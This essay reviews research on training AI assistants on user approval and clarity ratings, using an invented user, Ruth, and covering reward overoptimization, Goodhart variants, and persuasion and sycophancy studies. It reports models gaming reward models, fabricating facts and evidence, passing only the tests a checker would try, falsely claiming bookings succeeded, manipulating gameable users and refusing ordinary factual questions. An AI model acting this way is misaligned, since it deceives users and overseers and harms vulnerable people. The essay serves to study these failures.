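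True quality may also level off instead of falling. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained small language models against reward models that had learned from gold labels. By the end, between 41% and 66% of the gain in the trained-on score was not matched by a gain in the gold score, but the gold score had fallen from its peak by at most a tenth of a standard deviation. Wang and colleagues attribute the small decline to their penalty for drifting from the starting model. Users of such an assistant would be no worse off than at the peak, but its developer would infer large improvements that hadn't happened.

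In the same experiment, the errors that training made worse depended on what the reward model scored highly. One reward model scored invented details above honest uncertainty. Language models trained on its scores made up facts about nonexistent studies, laws and companies in 97% to 100% of test questions, up from 83% and 95% before training. Another reward model gave higher scores to displays of diligence. Models trained on its scores invented much less, but they left 67% to 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, typically explaining how to look up the answer instead.

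Neither reward model detected when a language model had adopted a user's wrong answer, yet sycophancy did not increase. Wang and colleagues' explanation is that neither reward model scored sycophantic answers higher than correct ones, so training did not favor sycophancy. This is less reassuring for clarity ratings, because these reward models were trained on judgments of quality, whereas one-sided facts and agreement have directly raised people's certainty in experiments. A reward model that predicts certainty would probably learn to score responses with these features higher.

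Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, add the amount of feedback to the picture. Their formula says that the best achievable gain in true quality grows in proportion to

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons behind the reward model and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, which raises the ceiling by only about 40%. Allowing more divergence than the data can support mostly exploits the reward model's mistakes. In their experiments, with up to 300,000 comparisons, optimization behaved much like picking the best of many bell-curve draws from noisy comparisons. The example of the sixteen drafts is therefore a fair picture of the early stages. But a large reward model again stood in for people, so the formula describes how well a company can raise its users'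 clarity ratings and doesn't say what those ratings are worth.

### Why a penalty for drifting may not help

The usual safeguard is to penalize the assistant for moving away from its starting point. Training maximizes the average reward minus λ times the KL divergence from that starting point, where the developer chooses λ. Developers hope the rating stays trustworthy as long as the assistant behaves roughly as it did when users supplied the ratings.

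*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that this can fail completely if the error P is heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of a very large error shrinks more slowly than any exponential. If an assistant behaves exactly as before in almost every conversation, but gives a response whose error exceeds t in a fraction 1/t of conversations, its average reward rises by at least about 1, however large t is. How far this moves the assistant from its original behavior depends on how rare such errors were to begin with.

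If errors follow a bell curve, the KL divergence grows quickly, from 5 for t = 10 to 50 for t = 100. If instead the chance of an error above t is 1/t³, the divergence falls from 0.37 for t = 10 to 0.08 for t = 100 and 0.01 for t = 1,000. The average reward goes up by as much as before while the penalty shrinks towards zero. Nearly all conversations are unchanged, so users get no more real benefit than from the original assistant. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also find that the outcome depends on the tail of the error. They distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, under which further optimization is useless, from a strong one, under which it does harm.

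This particular disaster looks unlikely for a clarity rating, because Ruth can't rate her clarity above 5 and, as Kwa and colleagues note, a bounded reward prevents it. A reward model that predicts a number between 1 and 5 is bounded, but one that learns from comparisons between conversations may give scores with no upper limit. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, which looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores. If an assistant used the best sequence they found in 1% of its responses, its reward would rise by 0.03, with a divergence of 13.

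Kwa and colleagues also prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, weakening the penalty makes true quality rise without limit. But Gao and colleagues saw it fall. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the errors there weren't independent, because responses with large errors may also have features that make them bad. Errors also depend on true quality when reassurance replaces examination, since a high P then comes with a low U. Neither a five-point scale nor a light tail prevents this. It happened in the invented example with twenty replies, where the rating never went above 4.6.

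A drift penalty doesn't address that problem either, because it discourages unusual behavior whether or not the behavior is harmful. Suppose the original assistant ends one conversation in ten by telling users that they have known the answer all along. Training it to do so every time would produce a divergence of log 10, or 2.3, about the same as picking the best of 26 drafts. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty had the same effect as stopping training early, since the gold score at any given distance from the original model was the same with or without it.

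Stopping early can still be worthwhile. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) found that well-tuned training with a drift penalty stayed stable, while an alternative without one overoptimized severely at one model size. The penalty limits how much training changes an assistant, but a developer still needs to know whether the early changes are improvements.

### Four kinds of failure

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways in which optimization can break the link between a measure and a goal. In one of them, regressional Goodhart, choosing the highest score selects for noise as well as quality, as with the sixteen drafts. If a company tests ten versions of an assistant and releases the one with the highest mean clarity rating, that version probably had some luck with its users, and its next average will probably be lower.

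In extremal Goodhart, optimization reaches cases where the earlier relationship between the proxy and the goal no longer holds. In ordinary conversations, a brief summary near the end may accompany both clarity and understanding, and a reward model could learn that more summary is better. Training might then produce conversations that are almost all summary, a kind no user has rated. Gao and colleagues think such failures explain most of the fall in their curves.

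Causal Goodhart occurs when someone intervenes on a sign of the goal rather than on the goal itself. Users who say "I've decided" may understand their options better than others because they have thought through the decision. If the assistant coaxes a user to say this, doing so may make her feel clearer even though she hasn't thought the decision through.

Adversarial Goodhart requires another party with its own aims. For example, a product team whose bonus depends on clarity ratings might move the rating screen to right after an encouraging farewell. In principle, the AI system could also be that party, though Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak for such strategies. Wang and colleagues have since reported a first, small sign of something similar. When a fixed rule decided which responses to check against the gold score, slightly more responses than expected landed just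 below the rule's threshold.

Fresh ratings from new users help with some of these failures. They would show that the winning version had scored well by luck, and that people don't like conversations made of summaries. Gao and colleagues estimate that retraining the reward model on new feedback k times during training would add β × d × log k to the final gold score. But fresh ratings wouldn't reveal the effect of coaxing users to say "I've decided" or of timing the rating screen well, because new users would feel clearer for the same reasons the earlier users did.

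### When the rating is safe to optimize

Light optimization is usually safe. If a company chooses once between two versions that differ only in the ways the sixteen drafts did, the winner's expected U is 0.4, and strange behavior has little room to develop. In the formulas from Gao and colleagues, the bend is small relative to the climb when d is small. But even light optimization isn't safe if quality declines from the first steps, as it did in the legal model.

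More optimization pressure is tolerable if the rating changes mainly because the user's understanding changes. A correlation between clarity and knowledge among past users doesn't establish this, because both could come from having read the leave policy before opening the chat. Training the assistant to raise clarity ratings wouldn't make anyone read the policy. The causal link is probably stronger when users can soon find out that they were wrong. If Ruth phones the pension office before she rates the conversation, the call may undo any empty reassurance the assistant gave her about her pension.

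It also helps if reassurance doesn't displace examination. One kind sentence at the start of a reply about unpaid leave still leaves room for examination, and a user with a free weekend has time for both. A developer could also require a minimum amount of examination, whatever its effect on the rating. In the invented example, if the minimum were 14 replies of examination, training on the rating would not change Ruth's conversation.

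A developer can't tell from the rating alone whether these conditions hold. Gao and colleagues could see the peak, and Wang and colleagues could see the plateau, only because they had a gold score to compare with the one they were optimizing. Without such a score, the rise from 4.2 to 4.6 in the invented example would look like an improvement.

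## How training on approval can teach an assistant to persuade

Training can teach an assistant to persuade without anyone intending it, and without the assistant having any aim of its own. Suppose Ruth writes that she is leaning towards moving in with her father, and during training the assistant drafts three replies. The first explains how to find out about carers' leave and asks whether her father wants her there. The second gives three good reasons for moving in. The third tells her that she has clearly looked at this from every side. If a reward model trained on clarity ratings predicts a 3.6 for the first draft and a 4.2 for each of the others, training will favor those two. Over many thousands of conversations, the assistant will produce more of whatever the high-scoring drafts have in common, while the developers see only that scores are rising.

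The draft with three reasons persuades Ruth of an option, while the draft that praises her thoroughness persuades her that she has thought enough. A clarity rating can reward both. The rating also doesn't depend on which option she ends up with. Suppose she thinks there is a 60% chance that moving in is the right choice, and her rating depends on how far that number is from 50%. Taking her to 80% would raise the rating as much as taking her to 20%, but it requires a shift of 20 points instead of 40. Training on clarity would therefore tend to favor arguments for whatever the user already prefers. Persuading her that she has thought enough requires no shift, because she can stay at 60% and still press 4 if she believes that nothing she could find out would change her mind.

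Researchers have mostly studied persuasion towards a particular answer or action, which is easier to measure.

### Convincing people of wrong answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for this effect in people who were trying to judge accurately. They used two tasks with known correct answers. In one, a language model chose between two answers to a question about a long text and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem. They trained models on each task with RLHF and asked people to judge outputs from before and after training. The 35 judges of the reading task had three minutes per answer and could consult the text. The ten judges of the programs, all students with Python experience, had ten minutes and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

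The researchers tried two reward models for the reading task. One was trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare replies from two chatbots, and the other on people's judgments of arguments in the same reading task.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Judges' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
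| Reading, judgments of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, while the share of correct outputs barely changed. The last column compares only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase there means that its wrong answers had become more convincing. The judges spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's and wrote slightly more tests, so they weren't putting in less effort.

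The judges also rated their confidence that each output was correct from 0% to 100%, which is the study's closest measure to a clarity rating. After training, they gave more of the wrong answers in the reading task a rating of 100%. In the programming task, the increase was mainly in ratings of 75%, perhaps because the students knew how easy it is to miss a bug in a hard program. Wen and colleagues call these results preliminary and warn against reading the numbers as true probabilities, because the payment scheme discouraged people from answering 50%.

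The trained reading model invented more plausible evidence than the original model did. In one example it made up statistics, and the judge cited them as the reason for agreeing. The researchers rewarded the programming model for passing the two easiest tests of each problem. It learned to write tangled programs that passed the three to five tests a judge was likely to think of but failed the full set. When the researchers rewarded true correctness instead, correctness improved and the remaining errors misled people far less often.

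The reading result has a serious problem. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) found that the code cut each text off after a few hundred words, which they estimate made 86% to 88% of the questions impossible to answer. The reward models never saw the text at all. Because the model being trained usually couldn't find the right answer and the reward model couldn't check it, the model had little to learn except how to sound right. In a rerun of the original setup, it gave the same letter as its answer about 98% of the time.

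Chandna and colleagues then supplied the full texts, switched to a newer model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, with the same kind of general reward model that had previously produced no gain. When they kept the newer model but removed the texts, it learned little beyond guessing, although its accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose. They reran only one of the three setups and did not repeat the study with human judges. Their objections to the programming result are weaker. The original study's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of programs, which may have encouraged dense code, but they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect.

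*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, includes a reply from the original team. They say that shortening inputs is common in training software, and that people with little time can't check long documents either. This is not a very convincing defense of the original claim about standard RLHF, because the paper hadn't mentioned the missing texts. But it describes a reflection assistant's situation quite well, because missing information is normal for clarity ratings, even if it looks like a bug in a reading test. A reward model trained on Ruth's transcript and her rating has no access to her employer's leave policy or her father's wishes, and Ruth may not know them either when she presses 4.

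The repaired experiment therefore suggests that training on approval is likely to go well when the person or model giving the score can tell a true answer from a false one, because being right is then a good way to score highly. Ruth could help by pasting the leave policy into the conversation, but her rating would still reward an accurate summary only if accuracy made her feel clearer.

Satisfaction scores can also rise as a model's language becomes more misleading. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that RLHF raised the share of replies with a perfect satisfaction score to over 80%, a 48% increase. On a product-recommendation benchmark, the trained model used more empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers, unverified claims and paltering, which means misleading someone with literally true statements.

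### Finding the users who can be swayed

Users rating conversations about their own lives aren't expected to be impartial, as judges in an experiment are. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied training on users' approval in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. (Carroll later co-wrote the critique of the reading experiment, but that critique doesn't dispute that optimizing for feedback creates an incentive to mislead.) The team had language models play the users and give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Over repeated rounds, they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that already had ordinary safety training, on the replies these simulated users liked most and least.

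Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds. In conversations about personal problems, the chatbot encouraged users who wanted an excuse to go back to drugs or violence. When a flight-booking tool failed, the chatbot told users that the booking had gone through, or tried to talk them out of the trip. In the setting most like Ruth's, users were unsure whether to do something for the first time, such as start smoking. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead. The simulation rewarded this because users who took the harmful step had a good experience and then rated the rest of the conversation higher. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic.

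They also tested what happens when most users reward good advice. In the conversations about personal problems, they made only some users "gameable", meaning willing to reward harmful encouragement. The background information for these users suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behavior in them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The same effect appeared in a further check where the background information didn't describe gameable users as gullible. Average ratings and random spot checks would probably miss this, since 98 conversations in 100 would look fine.

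The researchers tried to prevent the harm in two ways. They mixed standard safety data into the training, up to 75% of the total, but this reduced the harmful behavior only slightly. They also had another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove conversations in which it judged the chatbot's behavior harmful. This often helped, but no version of the filter worked best in every setting. In the booking task, the filter stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot learned to steer users away from booking at all, which is harder to spot.

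The trained chatbots often scored about the same as the original on public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity, so these tests gave little warning of the harmful behavior. When 2% of users were gameable, there was no difference in scores. Adding safety data improved the benchmark scores even where the harmful behavior remained. Training also increased harmful behavior in Google's Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters, so the result isn't limited to one small model.

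In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) repeated three of these settings with 11 models of up to 14 billion parameters. Half of the simulated users were gameable. Larger models exploited gameable users less in the therapy setting (a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and exploitation), but more in the settings about advice and political questions (+0.81 and +0.72).

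In the therapy setting, the researchers told the chatbot that it was a therapist and described the user as vulnerable. In the advice setting, the chatbot had to infer from the writing style that a user was looking for validation. When they gradually changed the advice setting to resemble the therapy one, larger models no longer exploited users more than smaller ones did. The researchers conclude that larger models respond better to explicit warnings, but are also better at picking up a validation-seeking tone and exploiting it. Ruth's assistant would not be told that she is vulnerable, so it could only infer this from the way she writes.

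Safety training looked more effective in this replication than in the earlier study. Two models of about 7 billion parameters without safety training exploited users in the therapy setting about as much as the smallest chatbots did, while chatbots of the same size with safety training showed little or no exploitation. The training method may explain the difference between the studies. Williams and colleagues picked the ten best-rated and ten worst-rated of every 160 replies, so one unusual harmful reply could enter the training data. Eshuijs and colleagues compared five replies to the same message, which mostly strengthens behavior that the model already shows. They also found that replies containing a question to the user earned higher rewards in the therapy and advice settings, so training on approval can encourage some of the behavior that a reflection assistant is supposed to have.

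Training on approval may make an assistant more lenient with everyone if it can't tell its users apart. *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (2026) reports this for chatbots trained to be empathetic, with simulated user satisfaction as the reward. When the chatbot had no information about the type of user, training made it more willing to endorse both people who were at fault and people who weren't, although it still distinguished between them. When it could see the user's traits, it learned to target particular users. Memory of past conversations can reveal those traits, so it is a risk as well as a convenience for a company with a reflection assistant.

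The replication by Eshuijs and colleagues used only models from before 2025, and every result in these simulations depends on how a language model simulates a user. Real people might give some of these replies low ratings, or be misled by others that no simulated user would rate highly.

### Training for changes in belief

In the largest experiments with real people, persuasion was the stated goal. For *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 UK adults talk to one of 19 language models. Most of the models had instructions to argue for a given position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared their final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

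One part of the study closely resembles what a company would do with clarity ratings. The researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each reply would change the user's opinion. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest prediction. For two Llama models, this increased the persuasive effect by 2.32 points, from a baseline of 7.3, and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points. For more advanced commercial models, the average gain in persuasion was only 0.63 points on a baseline of 9.8, perhaps because their drafts were more alike, so choosing among them made less difference.

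Another method trained the Llama models to imitate the most persuasive earlier conversations. It produced no detectable gain in persuasion and raised the share of accurate claims by 4.89 percentage points. So training on persuasive material doesn't have to make a model less truthful. In this study, accuracy fell when replies were selected for their predicted persuasiveness.

Much of the persuasive power came from the number of facts. Telling models to use facts and evidence worked better than any other strategy, including storytelling and appeals to the user's moral values. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. But this instruction also made some strong models less accurate. With it, 62% of claims by a March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

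Combining the most effective model, instructions and training gave an estimated effect of 15.9 points, or 26.1 points among people who had initially disagreed. Such a chatbot would make about 22 checkable claims per conversation, and 30% of them would be inaccurate, compared with 16% in the average condition. The errors seem to be mostly a by-product of making so many claims, since telling one model to use invented information made it less accurate but no more persuasive. A month later, 36% to 42% of the original effect of conversations with GPT-4o remained.

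These figures can't be applied to a reflection assistant, which has no position to defend and no instruction to persuade. But to train on clarity, the company could easily adapt the reward model that Hackenburg and colleagues built, so that it predicted changes in users' certainty instead of their agreement with a position. The adapted model might well give high scores to the same kind of response, packed with confidently stated facts. Ruth would then get twenty facts about pensions and Parkinson's disease, several of them wrong, and feel strongly that she had done her research.

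Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, trained newer models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, with a reward based almost entirely on how much a listener's belief changed. The model played a prosecutor in historical criminal trials from London's Old Bailey, with a fixed list of evidence. Another language model played a juror and stated after each of three turns how likely it was to convict. When the juror started at 10%, 100 steps of training the smaller model raised the juror's average final probability from about 59% to about 96%. During that training, the number of claims the model made using invented evidence rose from about one per trial to more than six. The model also began to press the juror directly, with phrases such as "I urge you to update your belief".

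No one had told the models to invent anything. Honest tactics such as logical argument were also associated with larger changes in belief, but the reward didn't distinguish them from dishonest ones. As training went on, the models became worse at recognizing that their own inventions were false, so some of the fabrication may have been confusion rather than deceit. This is another reason persuasion can occur without the developer or the model intending it.

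Listing the forbidden tactics in the prompt helped at first, but the models soon returned to them as training continued. Subtracting points for each forbidden tactic worked better. It cut their number by more than half, but also made the models much less persuasive. The penalty reduced pressure on the juror more than it reduced distortion of the facts. Some loss of persuasiveness would be welcome in a reflection assistant, but distortion is harder to detect than pressure in a conversation where nobody has a complete list of the evidence.

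Wei and colleagues used a simulated juror, and a person might be harder to convince with invented evidence. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) also trained models on the reactions of simulated audiences, in tasks that included sales and social media. It reports small gains in performance and sharp increases in deception and disinformation.

### How much do people's ratings favor agreement?

If people generally preferred replies that agreed with them, training on their choices would teach an assistant to agree. In experiments, users have liked chatbots that took their side. But *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Meta, provides the best evidence that ordinary preference data contain only a weak preference for agreement.

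The researchers examined three datasets in which people had compared chatbot replies. In HH-RLHF, paid workers wrote requests and chose the more helpful reply. Chatbot Arena contains votes by real users. Community Alignment contains choices by annotators in five countries and was designed to capture differences in values. The researchers had a language model grade each reply on a scale from strongly challenging the user to explicitly validating them, then counted how often people preferred the more agreeable reply.

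| Dataset | Preferred reply more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 10.6 points |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 8.6 points |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 1.5 points |

In all three datasets, the two replies most often agreed with the user equally. When one agreed more, raters modestly preferred it, choosing it about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena and 52% in Community Alignment.

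Much of the preference for agreeable replies was justified. Bhattacharjee and colleagues graded whether the user's claim deserved agreement, and often found large gaps where it did. For valid factual claims, the gap was 14.5 points in HH-RLHF and 14.2 in Chatbot Arena. People who prefer a reply that confirms something true are not asking for flattery. Where users made invalid moral claims or misjudged a conflict with someone else, the gap varied from 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena to 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment, whose annotators slightly preferred the less agreeable replies. How much ratings favor agreement depends heavily on who gives them and what they think they are judging.

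The 23.4 figure should worry a builder most, because Chatbot Arena's voters are ordinary users like Ruth. But the two replies in each comparison usually came from different models, so the more agreeable one may have won for its style or detail. Voters who come to compare chatbots may also have nothing at stake in the conversation.

The study examined existing preferences and did not train a model on them, so it can't show how much training would amplify a small gap. Even a justified preference might cause trouble, because if most users' claims are valid, a reward model may learn that agreement in general earns high ratings and apply this to claims that are wrong. Whether that happens depends on how easily the reward model can recognize a valid claim. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) notes that most earlier evidence of amplification was observational, and often left it unclear whether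 the reward, the training algorithm or both were responsible. The GPT-4o update is one such case.

### Other sources of agreement

Sycophancy could also come from a language model's ratings, since many developers use a model as the judge during training, with written criteria called a rubric. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 values that seemed likely to make such a judge favor sycophancy, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony, and had a model write rubrics for them. Their request didn't mention agreement, but the rubric for social harmony rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

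For each of 20 values, the researchers trained one copy of a small Llama model with a rubric that emphasized the value and another with a rubric that favored its opposite. After 1,000 steps, the models trained to emphasize the values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases and the others in 36.9%, an average gap of 2.95 points. The average gap was 0.34 points after ten steps, and by the end the gap was in the same direction for all 20 values. With a neutral rubric, the rate of inappropriate agreement was 37.9%. The effect is consistent but small, especially since the researchers had searched for values that would produce it. With 20 values chosen at random, the gaps went in both directions.

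The researchers found a larger effect without any training. They gave 14 models a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the user's message, much as a memory feature might. Inappropriate agreement rose for every model, by an average of 6.97 points, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference, and a long conversation between the profile and the message weakened the effect. The profiles and messages were synthetic, so the size of the effect in real use is unknown.

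In the UK experiments, by contrast, giving the chatbot information about the user increased persuasion by less than half a point. The two results are compatible, because a profile may make a model more likely to agree with the user without making it much better at changing the user's mind. For Ruth, who already leans towards moving in, agreement may be enough. If the assistant remembers that she describes herself as a devoted daughter, it could agree with her plan more readily even if it had never been trained on ratings. A company that saw this after a training run might blame the ratings when the memory feature was responsible. Comparing the same version with and without the profile would separate the effect of the profile from that of the ratings.

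### What this means for clarity ratings

Human ratings can reward unwarranted agreement when raters want to hear it or can't tell that it is unwarranted. How often this happens depends on the raters, the questions and what the raters can check. The broader claim that human ratings teach flattery now looks too strong. Preference data often reward agreement for good reasons, some groups of raters hardly favor it at all, and the repaired reading experiment shows that training on a reward learned from human votes can make a model more accurate.

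The last of these points is a problem for reflection assistants, because Ruth can't check many of the claims in her conversation before she rates it. We can also learn little about certainty from the Meta data, because the annotators chose the better reply and didn't report how sure they felt. When researchers did train or select for changes in belief, accuracy fell slightly but measurably in the UK experiments, and fabrication rose sharply in the simulated trials. Both involved an assigned position, so neither shows that training on clarity would do the same. Still, they suggest that slanted and careless information is a more likely result than compliments. A developer who tests only for flattery could approve an assistant that never praises Ruth but gives her six true reasons to move in with her father and two false ones, and leaves her feeling very clear.

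## How training on approval can end deliberation early

An assistant can leave Ruth feeling clear just by stopping at the right moment, without telling her anything slanted or false. Suppose that in its first reply it goes through her reasons for moving in with her father, and she says she is 70% sure what to do. In its second reply, it mentions a risk she has overlooked, that someone who resigns at 54 may never get another permanent job. Her certainty drops to 55%. In its third, it asks whether she could try the move before giving up her job, and she realizes she could do so by taking six months' unpaid leave. She is now 80% sure, and her plan has changed.

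If the assistant had used its second reply to wish her well with the move, her rating would have stayed at 70. Which of these conversations training favors depends on how the developer turns her ratings into a reward.

| Reward (invented ratings) | Wrap up at 70 | Name the cost and continue |
|---|---|---|
| Rating right after the second reply | 70 | 55 |
| Average of all ratings | 70 | 68.3 |
| Final rating | 70 | 80 |
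| Sum of all ratings | 140 | 205 |

An assistant rewarded turn by turn learns to end conversations early. Naming the drawback lowers the next rating by 15 points, and the third reply gets the reward for the 25-point recovery. Averaging the ratings narrows the gap between the shorter and longer conversations but still favors the shorter one. Rewarding only the final rating puts the longer conversation ahead by 10 points, as does adding up the changes between ratings (−15 + 25 = 10). Adding up the ratings themselves also favors the longer conversation, but it would reward the assistant for keeping Ruth talking indefinitely while her rating stayed at 80.

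### What a reward at the end leaves unsolved

When the assistant writes its second reply, nobody knows whether Ruth will resolve her doubt. If she has a chance p of reaching 80 and otherwise stays at 55, naming the drawback gives an expected final rating of 55 + 25p, which is above 70 only if p is above 0.6. So even an assistant rewarded for the final rating would learn not to mention drawbacks that usually have no neat solution, though Ruth may most need to hear about those. She might also do best to end the chat at 55 and phone her employer in the morning. She would still be deliberating, but her final rating would make the chat look like a failure.

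The final rating also doesn't show how she reached it. The third reply could have raised it from 55 to 80 by telling her that things work out for people who follow their hearts. The closest existing experiment is *RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025), which trained a small language model to comfort simulated users and rewarded it for the user's mood at the end of the conversation. On a test with similar simulated users, training raised the model's score from 13.3 to 79.2 out of 100 when it wrote out its reasoning before each reply, and to 61.7 when it didn't. The researchers observed that models trained without the reasoning step tended to settle on generic lines such as "You're not alone". A better mood was a fair goal for a model meant to comfort people. But each conversation ended as soon as the user's emotional goal was met, and a reflection assistant designed to stop whenever its user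 felt sure would end deliberation early.

A single reward at the end also makes learning harder, because it doesn't show which of twenty replies deserved the credit. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) notes that this gets worse as interactions lengthen. *EIBench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the final outcome as the main reward but adds feedback for each turn, based on how the reply changed a simulated user's feelings. This method raised a small model's score from −22.4 to +22.4, on a scale where 0 means no overall improvement. If a developer did the same with certainty, however, the reply that named the cost would lose credit because certainty fell 15 points, which would bring back some of the original problem. *MICA* (2026), another method for emotional support, combines each turn's improvement with longer-range credit to avoid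 judging replies only by their immediate effect.

### What happened when Meta trained on hearts

Meta's experiment with heart reactions shows what rewarding single replies can do outside a simulation. The reward model scored only the latest reply, regardless of where the conversation might go next. Han and colleagues trained two versions on its predictions, with weights of 0.1 and 0.3, and these drew 9.7% and 28% more hearts than a baseline trained without those predictions. Each version answered at least a million prompts from live users. At about one heart per thousand replies, a million prompts would bring roughly 1,000 hearts for the baseline, 1,100 for the 0.1 version and 1,280 for the 0.3 version. The smaller increase is only just statistically significant (p = 0.034), while the larger one is very unlikely to be due to chance.

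Helpfulness scores from a separate reward model trained on expert judgments fell from 1.53 to 1.46 in the version with less weight on hearts and to 1.28 in the version with more. Han and colleagues report these as drops of 4% and 16%. The percentages are hard to interpret because scores of this kind have no natural zero, but the second drop is clearly larger.

Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the first version. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.0% with the lower weight and 2.8% with the higher one. When one user greeted the chatbot partway through a conversation, the reply that scored well for predicted hearts said it had been nice chatting and wished them a wonderful day. When another user said their day was going badly, the first version ended its reply by asking what was on their mind, while the higher-scoring reply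 ended by reminding them that tough times are temporary and offering resources. The most heavily trained version answered a user's repeated gibberish with a goodbye every time.

The researchers traced this to the training data. People tend to give hearts as they finish a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one. A user may tap the heart under a goodbye to thank the chatbot for the whole conversation, but in the training data the heart is attached to the goodbye. Training then made the chatbot say goodbye more often, including in conversations that had barely started.

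Replies in the most heavily trained version were only 2% shorter, so length doesn't explain the change. Follow-up questions had halved even in the version with the lower weight, where Han and colleagues saw no obvious exploitation of the reward. They suggest using hearts only to choose among replies that are already helpful enough, though they didn't test this.

Some of the missing questions were probably not useful. The researchers counted any question at the end of a reply, and their example, "How can I help you further?", wouldn't help Ruth deliberate. The goodbyes may also be less of a problem with clarity ratings. If every user sees a rating screen after every conversation, a goodbye no longer indicates which conversations get rated. But people who have made up their minds probably give higher clarity ratings and also tend to wrap up, so a reward model could still learn that wrapping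 up predicts high clarity ratings.

### Why ratings can undervalue questions

Earlier work that did not involve hearts found a similar pattern. In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) took conversations in which one person supported, taught or tried to persuade another, and had language models write that person's next message at each point. In the emotional support conversations, human supporters asked a follow-up question in 27.9% of their messages, compared with 10.8% for GPT-3.5. The human supporters asked what the other person meant in 3.1% of their messages, and GPT-3.5 never did.

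To look for a cause, the team trained an open model, Mistral 7B, in two stages. The first stage, imitating example answers, had no detectable effect on how well the model's questions and acknowledgments matched those of the human supporters. The second stage, training on preferences between pairs of answers, made the match worse the longer it went on. In the preference data, 13.8% of the preferred answers contained a question, compared with 18.4% of the rejected ones. After this stage, the model asked follow-up questions in 16% of messages, down from 20%, and gave bare acknowledgments such as "I see" in 19%, up from 12%. The margins of error overlap, the preferences were synthetic, and the models are now three years old. Still, a shift from questions to bare acknowledgments would be bad for a reflection assistant.

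Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) offer an explanation in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*. A rater comparing an answer with a question can judge what the answer contains, but has to guess what the question would lead to. "Does your employer offer carers' leave?" looks less helpful than a list of five things to consider, even if Ruth's answer would change her plan. But the simulations by Eshuijs and colleagues showed that ratings don't always discourage questions.

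### Rewarding questions for what they lead to

Zhang and colleagues therefore delayed the comparison by one exchange. A simulated user answered the assistant's clarifying question, the assistant replied, and the researchers then compared that reply with a direct answer. Ties went to the direct answer, to discourage needless questions. They tested this on factual questions that may have several readings, such as one about "football", and scored how well the assistant's answers matched what different users had meant. Llama 3 scored 36.5 out of 100 when trained this way and 30.9 when trained with a standard reward model, which had learned from comparisons of single replies.

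Deciding when to ask was harder. In a test of whether a model answered directly when it should, a version that could either ask a question or answer scored 61.9%, compared with 55.4% for asking at random just as often.

*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) evaluates each possible reply by simulating the next few turns and scoring the whole conversation on whether the task succeeds, how much the user has to read and write, and how engaging a language model rates it. In one example, a user wants code that splits a text file into words. One reply makes several assumptions and supplies the code, while another asks about the details first. A judge of immediate helpfulness preferred the first reply, but the second scored much higher when the simulation covered the next two or three turns.

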